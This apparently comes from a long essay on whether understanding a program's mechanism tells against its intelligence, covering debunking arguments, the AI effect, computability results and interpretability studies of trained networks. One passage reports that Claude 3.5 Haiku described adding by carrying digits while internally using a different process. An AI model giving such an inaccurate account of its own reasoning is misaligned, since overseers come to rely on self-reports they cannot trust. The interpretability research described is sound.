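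Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that a critic who calls a language model just a next-token predictor could go further and call it just a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words. Most people feel that this goes too far. The three philosophers think this is because what a thing is depends partly on what its makers were improving it for, and developers adjusted the model's numbers to predict tokens. But by that standard, "next-token predictor" is also out of date, because developers went on to adjust the numbers for answering questions and giving advice.

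Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that language models are like Play-Doh rather than WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 began as a product for driving water out of machinery. They classify it as still just a water displacer because, although many people use it as a lubricant, the company has hardly changed the basic formula to suit them.

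That may settle what a language model is for, but not what it can do. The three philosophers call WD-40 "just a water displacer" but agree that it is good at lubricating. Similarly, a model could be just a next-token predictor and still be good at algebra. The product comparison is therefore less of a problem for a critic than it seems, but it also gives the critic less to work with, because "just" no longer rules out any ability.

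Their other argument is about explanation. It compares two imaginary models, one that answers questions about baseball and one that gives advice on baking. The baseball model can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is very bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain why, because both models produce text that way. An explanation has to mention what each model learned about the relations between words. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber liken the "just next token" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that selection acts only on genes. They think that view fails, because genes have to work together in a genome and selection acts on the genome as well. Some biologists would dispute this, but the baseball example doesn't depend on it.

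### Better and worse debunking arguments

Not every deflationary argument is a fallacy. Hussain and colleagues exempt critics who document particular failures or who have a theory of what is missing. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues (two of the four work at Google) offer a way to tell the stronger arguments from the weaker ones. By their test, a non-mental explanation makes a mental one unnecessary only if accepting one means rejecting the other and the non-mental explanation is the better of the two.

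The argument "It has no beliefs, it only multiplies matrices" works only if a mathematical explanation of what a machine does rules out an explanation by beliefs. A neuroscientist might explain why a man took his umbrella by describing the man's nerve cells, while the man's wife might say he believed it would rain. Most people would accept both explanations. A few philosophers think the nerve cells make the belief redundant, and they can consistently say the same about matrix multiplication in a machine. Anyone else who makes the argument has to explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in a machine if they don't in a man.

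"It was only predicting tokens" is also a poor explanation of a language model's answers. The Sally-Anne task is a standard test of whether children understand other people's minds. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a language model answers "in the basket", a critic can say that it was only predicting tokens, but the critic could have said the same if it had answered "in the box". The explanation fits every possible answer, so it can't predict which one the model will give. The hypothesis that the model can reason about what people believe predicts that it will also succeed on quite different stories about mistaken beliefs.

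A critic who says that the model is matching superficial patterns in familiar stories has a much better argument. This explanation competes with the mental one, and it predicts that the model will fail when small changes to the story affect the answer. Researchers found such failures in models from 2023. The claim that the model "predicts tokens" doesn't help to decide between the two explanations, because a model could predict tokens by either method.

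Memorisation is a similar case. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now often called Blockhead, that holds a conversation entirely from a lookup table. Millière and Buckner propose to treat "the model is a Blockhead" as the default hypothesis and see whether the evidence can refute it. They think it can, because models also combine patterns from their training data into new text. The proposal is fair to both sides because it specifies a rival process that new questions can test for.

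Even then, a failure needs interpreting. Models used to have trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to poor eyesight. They also discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died. Such a mistake need not mean a complete absence of reasoning, because people make similar ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. They can reason, but they gave the familiar answer before checking the question.

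The debunking argument that Grzankowski and colleagues find most plausible is about consciousness. Models learn from a vast number of passages in which people describe their feelings, so a model would presumably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two probabilities are nearly equal:

P(model describes feelings | it has them) ≈ P(model describes feelings | it has none)

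The descriptions are then almost worthless as evidence of feeling, although this doesn't show that the model feels nothing. The argument is much weaker against problem-solving. A model can imitate the look of a correct proof without being able to prove anything, but a proof that merely looks correct will usually contain a mistake. When a model regularly solves new and difficult problems, imitation of style is no longer a good explanation for its success.

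The linguist Emily Bender's position is strongest when read this way. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she co-wrote, argues that readers supply the meaning they find in a model's text. People can't help imagining a speaker behind fluent language and working out what that speaker meant. They would do so even if there were no speaker, so the impression of talking to someone who understands is very poor evidence of understanding. ELIZA's users mistakenly had the same impression.

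Bender and her co-authors also made a stronger claim, that a model's text isn't grounded in any intention to communicate or in any model of the world or of the reader, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". On this argument, the model's history rules out understanding as even a possible explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions by predicting what they write, and that training on human preferences makes this more likely. This possibility doesn't show that models do learn to represent intentions, but the claim that they can't also needs evidence, and the absence of listeners from the data isn't enough. Bender also argues that nothing can learn meaning from the form of language alone. If that is sound, it identifies exactly what is missing, and the charge of mere redescription doesn't apply to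 it.

### Why explained mechanisms stop seeming intelligent

The inference that a program isn't intelligent because its code is dull attracts even people who would reject it in writing. Alan Turing suggested a reason in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he described the idea of intelligence as "emotional rather than mathematical". He thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that we are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Two people may therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules.

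Weizenbaum's observer, who loses interest in ELIZA once he has seen its procedures, is first one of these people and then the other. Weizenbaum had thought about this effect before ELIZA, when he wrote a program in the early 1960s that played five-in-a-row. He suggested that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool people for a while. One could measure the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on, and by that measure publishing the code ends the program's success.

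But the machine doesn't change when someone learns its rules. If the observer thought it intelligent before and unintelligent afterwards, he was wrong on one of the two occasions, and we can't tell which from Turing's remark. Yudkowsky's essay *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) distinguishes explaining a thing from explaining it away, using Keats's complaint in a poem that science would unweave the rainbow and empty the mines of gnomes. Physicists explained the rainbow by the way raindrops bend light, and the rainbow is still there. But explaining the noises in the mines without gnomes explained the gnomes away, because the noises had been the only reason to believe in them.

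ELIZA's replies were the only evidence that it understood its users, and a list of keywords and stock phrases accounts for them completely, so explaining the program left no reason to think it understood anyone. But if someone could explain step by step how a model solves a hard geometry problem, the model would still be able to solve it, just as a rainbow is still there after its optics are explained. Yudkowsky and Soares observe on the If Anyone Builds It website that a complicated thing comes to feel as straightforward as a Lego car once we see how the parts fit together. How mysterious or straightforward a system feels is a poor guide to whether it is intelligent.

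In a historical version of this, the "AI effect", people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known statement of it around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in *CV*, his online curriculum vitae, Tesler corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The correction matters because his version is about how people define intelligence in order to keep it for humans, and he applied it to the abilities of animals as well. Under this definition, no machine could ever count as intelligent, whatever it learned to do.

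Aaronson gives the standard examples of chess and Go. People considered chess the highest form of human strategy until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then said Go was far deeper until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The next test was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aaronson bet a friend $100 that AI would pass it by 2026. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

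Changing the test for intelligence after a machine passes it can be reasonable, though. Before Deep Blue, everyone who played chess well was a human who could also hold a conversation and find the way home, so skill at chess was a good sign of wide ability. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that the sign was unreliable and gave people good reason to look for a better one. Learning how Deep Blue chose its moves would not, by itself, have given them that reason. The case for changing the test also gets weaker when a single system passes many of the tests, because narrow skill no longer explains its success.

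### Experiments on the AI effect

Psychologists have looked for the effect in experiments. In 2023 Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants in all. They began with a list of 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI to some degree, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten are distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons 2023) reports that 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

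In the main test, about 800 other people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but readers of the AI article considered logic and language just as essential as the other group did. This fits poorly with the simple version of the AI effect, in which an ability loses its status once machines have it. However, Santoro and Monin asked participants what is essential to being *human*, not what counts as intelligent, and participants didn't learn how an AI system works. The data were also collected before ChatGPT was widely known, so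 people who use chatbots every day may react differently.

Research on art comes closer to showing a change in standards. In the preprint *Moving the Goal Posts*, some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others saw only human work. Those who had seen the AI sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when its label attributed it to AI, because they considered it less creative. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

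None of these experiments tests what happens when people understand the mechanism. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) come closer in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, which tested people's knowledge of AI and measured how willing they were to use it. In four polls, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted that people who knew more about AI would be more willing to use it. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

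The results mostly went the other way:

| Sample | What the study measured | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 online participants | Reported use of AI over six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI | −0.04 |

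The students answered 25 questions and rated their willingness on a scale from 1 to 5, so a student with ten more correct answers would give a rating about half a point lower, a noticeable but not huge difference. About 42 per cent of the students failed an attention check, but the result remained significant without them. A comparison of 27 countries showed a relationship in the same direction.

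Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical, and that this awe makes them want to use it. In the study of 1,006 Americans, each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.09 drop in how magical AI seemed. In their last study, people who knew more were less keen on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctively human attributes, but keener on it for other tasks. This is what one would expect if knowledge makes AI seem less magical, because few people find tasks like calculation magical to begin with.

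The result most relevant to inferring a lack of intelligence from dull code comes from a check that Tully and colleagues made to rule out another explanation. Among the 1,000 online participants, those who knew more about AI found it less magical and less awe-inspiring, but they rated it as *more* capable, by 0.07 for each correct answer. People can evidently find AI less magical without thinking it less capable. The studies measured people's knowledge rather than teaching them about AI, so the knowledge may not have caused the difference. People who already thought AI capable may have chosen to learn more about it.

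## What reading a program can and cannot reveal about its behaviour

To defend judging a machine by its code, people often say that a computer only does what it is told. The remark goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the best-known note, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

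Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Turing pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that her sentence doesn't contain the word "only". Her sentence is hard to dispute as written, but adding "only" turns it into a limit on what machines can do. Turing thought people accept this limit because they mistakenly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Chess is a counterexample, because its rules fit on a page but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

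Turing reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. They would have a point, since dice are surprising too, but his reply depends only on the claim that someone can know all of a machine's rules and still not know what it will do.

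Reading a program's code reveals less about its behaviour if the program learns. Turing predicted that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. A reader of microgpt's code is in the same position, because nobody wrote a rule that puts *u* after *q*.

### Universality

In another of her notes, Lovelace called it an error to suppose that a machine whose results are numbers must be doing only arithmetic, because the numbers could also stand for letters or other symbols. Later work went further, showing that a few trivial operations are enough to carry out any algorithm.

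A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It gives 0 if both are 1, and otherwise it gives 1. Four of these gates can control the hallway light, which should be on when exactly one of the switches *x* and *y* is up:

*n* = NAND(*x*, *y*)

light = NAND(NAND(*x*, *n*), NAND(*y*, *n*))

If only the first switch is up, *n* is 1, the two inner gates give 0 and 1, and the light is on. If both are up, *n* is 0, the inner gates both give 1, and the light is off. A fifth gate, NAND(*n*, *n*), gives 1 only when both switches are up. Its output followed by the light's is the sum of *x* and *y* in binary, so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is two. Five identical gates can therefore add, although none of them can add on its own.

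Engineers build larger adders out of smaller ones, and processors out of adders and similar circuits. The operations in a neural network can be combined into the same circuits, since 1 − ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is a NAND gate for inputs of 0 and 1.

The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Computer scientists generally accept that for every algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. A system is called universal if it can imitate every Turing machine.

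Rule 110 is one of the simplest universal systems known. It acts on a row of 0s and 1s, updating all of them at once. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states it in a sentence: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides are 1. Starting from a single 1, the first few rows are:

```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
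```

Cook had already proved that this rule can imitate any Turing machine. His 2009 paper shows how to translate the machine's table and tape into a starting row, made of a central pattern with a repeating pattern on either side. The sequence 01101001101000 appears in a later row if and only if the original machine stops. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the imitation's running time grows only polynomially with the original machine's, although mathematicians had first assumed it would be hopelessly slow.

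Rule 110 is the same whatever it computes. Its computations differ only in their starting row, much as two language models with the same architecture differ in their weights.

*A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, a recent preprint (Noronha, 2026), shows that even rules that produce only frozen or oscillating patterns on their own can be combined to reproduce Rule 110. Noronha assigns three such rules to cells in the repeating order 1, 2, 3 and writes each cell of Rule 110 as a block of three. The result is an exact copy of Rule 110 that takes three steps for each original one. Rule 110 treats left and right differently, but none of the three rules does. Their order supplies the direction, because 1, 2, 3 read backwards is a different sequence. The mixture is not simpler than Rule 110, since describing it took more information.

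So memory and time limit what a system can compute, but the simplicity of its parts does not. A universal system needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and a network of a given size can hold only a limited number of gates.

### A ten-entry program

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that shows how much a very short program can hide. Take all the Turing machines that have a certain number of states and use only the symbols 0 and 1. Start each on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever and others stop, and the busy beaver is the one that runs longest before stopping. (Radó also counted the 1s left on the tape.)

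A state is just a label for the row of the table that the machine is currently using. This is the whole program of the five-state winner:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
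| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | Stop | Write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A. Its first eight steps go as follows, with the machine's new position in bold:

| Step | State | Cell holds | Tape afterwards | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 1 **0** 0 0 | B |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 1 1 **0** 0 | C |
| 3 | C | 0 | 0 1 1 1 **0** | D |
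| 4 | D | 0 | 0 1 1 **1** 1 | A |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 1 **1** 1 1 | C |
| 6 | C | 1 | 0 **1** 0 1 1 | E |
| 7 | E | 1 | **0** 0 0 1 1 | A |
| 8 | A | 0 | 1 **0** 0 1 1 | B |

A careful reader can work out from the table what makes the machine stop. It stops only if it finds a 0 while in state E, and it enters E only from C, after finding a 1 and moving left. It therefore stops when, in state C, it reaches a 1 that has a 0 immediately to its left. At step 6 it was in state C and found a 1, but the cell to the left also held a 1. It is not obvious from the table whether the machine will ever stop, let alone that it will do so at step 47,176,870.

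Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. Its running time is easy to check by running it on a computer, but it was hard to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. Each of the ten entries in a machine's table can be a stop or any of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions, five states), which makes 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. Specifying one of them takes 44 bits, fewer than the 48 needed to store the word "beaver". In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case (107 steps), predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state one.

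*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved him wrong. The proof fills in an entry of a machine's table only when the machine first needs it, and treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. The ones that stop are easy to deal with. For the others, the collaborators wrote "deciders", programs that look for a proof that a machine will run forever. Most deciders search for a collection of situations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops. For example, if a machine in state A reads a 0, moves right and stays in A, it will keep moving right along the blank tape forever.

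All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far more than any computer could run one at a time. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

A sixth state adds only two entries to the table, but the longest-running six-state machine found so far takes more steps than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Another six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough calculation gives this a chance of less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it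 won't happen. Blanchard and colleagues predict that the six-state value will never be proved, knowing that others have made similar predictions before.

### Rice's theorem

No single decider could have handled every machine, because Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A modern version of the proof supposes that such an algorithm exists. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the code of any program and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so the algorithm can't exist.

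In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can tell correctly from the code, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for stopping. Let the property be "gives the right answers to at least 90 of these 100 problems". Some program, G, has it, if only because someone has stored the answers in it. Now take any program M, along with its input, and write a new program T that works like this when given a problem:

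1. Run M and ignore the result.
2. Answer the problem exactly as G would.

If M stops, T goes on to step 2 and gives the same answers as G, so it has the property. If M never stops, T never reaches step 2 or answers anything, so it lacks the property. A test for whether T gives good answers would therefore also show whether M stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every M. The same construction works for any other property that a program lacks if it never answers. If a program that never answers has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

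The result applies to intelligence when it is defined as a capacity to solve problems. Any mechanical rule for judging from a program's code whether it is intelligent, such as "short and repetitive means not intelligent", will misjudge some programs or give no answer for them.

A rule that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, and Rice's theorem does not show that any particular program's behaviour is impossible to determine. The busy beaver collaborators determined whether 181 million machines halt. Their deciders were allowed to answer "unknown", and practical tools for checking software get around the theorem in the same way.

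A general test is also possible when the property includes a time limit. To check whether a program gives the right answers to 90 of these problems within an hour each, we can run it for an hour on each problem. Developers set a similar limit when they cap the length of a language model's answers. microgpt, for example, always stops after 16 tokens at most. For such a model, the obstacle to knowing everything it will do is the number of possible inputs rather than Rice's theorem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

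The theorem also doesn't apply to how a program gets its answers. Inspecting the code can often settle whether it contains a loop or is a lookup table. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires a certain kind of process, and not just good answers, may learn more from the code than from any number of tests. As an example of tests failing, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to work out from the replies what it would do with a new number, though someone with the code could have found out by following it.

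None of this is evidence that a given program is intelligent. Rule 110 is universal, but if the starting row is all 0s, it stays all 0s forever. The five-state busy beaver is extremely hard to predict, but it runs for 47 million steps without doing anything useful. Turing remarked that most programs we could put into a machine would make it do something senseless or apparently random, so unforeseeable behaviour is common among programs.

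### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Knowing every part of a real machine may not be enough to understand how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly and record every switch at every moment, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

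In one experiment, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any of 186 others stopped just one. Those 186 carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game happened to need during start-up and the others didn't, so it would be naive to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

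Other methods went wrong in similar ways. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording presented was directly connected with brightness. A statistical technique for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another technique reduced all the activity to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it computes.

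Electrical engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers to the arithmetic unit, and stores the result. In Marr's terms, Jonas and Kording had a perfect description of the hardware and a fair idea of what the machine was for, but their methods didn't recover this procedure, which lies between the two.

The chip's designers understood it, so the study doesn't show that it is beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, which they admit to having used naively, and they warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. They also had the chip do something complicated. The effects of disabling a transistor would have been much easier to interpret if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation. A better theory would have helped too, because a researcher who suspected that the chip contained adders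 could have looked for them.

In 2017, Jonas and Kording mentioned artificial neural networks as another system people were trying to reverse-engineer, and considered the more complex ones completely opaque. An investigator can record and alter every number in a network, just as Jonas and Kording could with every transistor in the 6502. But nobody laid out the inside of a trained network, whereas the 6502 had designers who could say where its adder was.

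## What researchers find inside trained networks

Interpretability is the study of what computations a trained network performs. Researchers have no designer to ask, so some began with tasks small enough that they could check an explanation against every possible input.

The best-known early case is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. Their main network had one layer, like microgpt, but used lists of 128 numbers where microgpt uses 16. Each of the 113 numbers was a separate token with random starting weights, so nothing in the code indicated that 20 comes after 19.

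### Addition on a dial

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. This works like a dial with 113 marks and a hand that moves 14 marks for every unit. For the number 100, the hand moves 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns plus 44 marks. For 20, it moves 280 marks and stops at mark 54. Making both movements takes the hand to mark 98, which is also where it stops for the number 7, because 7 × 14 = 98. Full turns don't change where the hand stops, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.

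The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of the hand's angle:

| Number | Mark | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 140.2° | −0.768 | 0.640 |
| 20 | 54 | 172.0° | −0.990 | 0.139 |

It then combines the two angles, A and B, with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.67

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.74

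These are the cosine and sine of mark 98. The last step gives every possible answer a score, which is higher the closer that answer's own angle, C, is to the combined one:

score = cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

For the answer 7, the angles are equal and the score is cos 0 = 1, the highest possible. But one dial isn't enough, because the number 15 stops at mark 97, right next to 98, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and adds up the scores:

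| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

A wrong answer may do well on some of the dials, but only the right one gets full marks on all five. (The table counts the dials equally, while the real network gives each its own weight.)

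Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five dials from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons, which are the numbers in the middle of the feed-forward layer, with the values that trigonometric formulas predicted. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. These results would be unlikely if the network only vaguely resembled the theory.

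Before it developed this method, the network spent the first 1,400 passes through the training data memorising the answers, reaching perfect accuracy on those sums while failing on sums it hadn't seen. The dials then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, with no visible effect on the test results. After that, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call grokking. The cause seems to be weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step and so favours methods that need less weight. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

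### Dullness one level up

The weights contained a trigonometric method that appeared nowhere in the training program. Any mechanism that researchers come to understand will look like ordinary mathematics, so the fact that this one uses only sines and cosines is as weak an argument against intelligence as the dullness of the code.

Inspecting a network can show how much its mechanism covers. The training program and the architecture were the same at pass 1,400 and pass 14,000, and the operations were equally plain. But the early network had in effect a table of about 3,800 sums, which was no help with the other 8,900, while the later one had a method that worked for all the sums. The method is general only within a tiny domain. The network can't add modulo 114, and a lookup table could hold all 12,769 answers.

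Later work complicates this account without overturning it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other researchers changed the training settings and obtained qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, so these features are not unique to language-model architectures.

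Networks also learned modular multiplication, but their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, so researchers suspected a messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent mess came from the analysis. The network first rewrites each number as a power of a fixed number, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis accounts for this conversion, a few clean frequencies appear. A mechanism that looks disordered may therefore be a simple one that nobody has yet described in the right terms.

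### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a far more complex network than one that adds on a dial. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Individual neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for the feed-forward layers, with 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which, then tested the resulting hypothesis by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

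When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using a stored fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The only number that is close to 92 and ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

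The stored fact about 6 and 9 also turned up in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the last digit again depends on 6 plus 9. To test whether the feature storing this fact determined that digit, the researchers swapped it for the one that handles 9 plus 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have affected a citation, so this is good evidence that the mechanism is fairly general.

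The second case is a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The features suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, rather than simply recalling a memorised link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the state to find the capital. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside this route, so real models seem to mix reasoning with shortcuts.

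The third case concerns rhyme. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model prepared possible rhymes in advance rather than improvising until the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also planted the words "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70 per cent of the time. These results are evidence that a system trained to predict the next token can take account of words further ahead.

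These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute network is imperfect, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to some parts of the text rather than others. The researchers found planned rhymes in about half of the poems, and couldn't tell whether the model wrote the others without planning or the method missed the plan. So the study shows that the model sometimes reasons in two steps and sometimes plans, but not how often.

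### Concepts a model is ready to name

A second Anthropic study, from July 2026, tested intermediate steps on larger sets of prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At every layer, a model holds a list of numbers for the current token. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list would alter the final list, from which the model reads off its next token. They used gradients, as training does, but averaged them over later positions and a thousand texts:

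*J* = average of (∂ final list / ∂ current list)

Multiplying the current list by *J*, rescaling it, and applying the model's last grid of weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the current list would tend to make the model write that token at some point, in some context, even if not in this one. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a grid of rates like *J*.

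To answer one prompt, the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the "spider" component of the list with an "ant" component and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer. If the "ant" component already contained a little of the number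 6, and the swap were just inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

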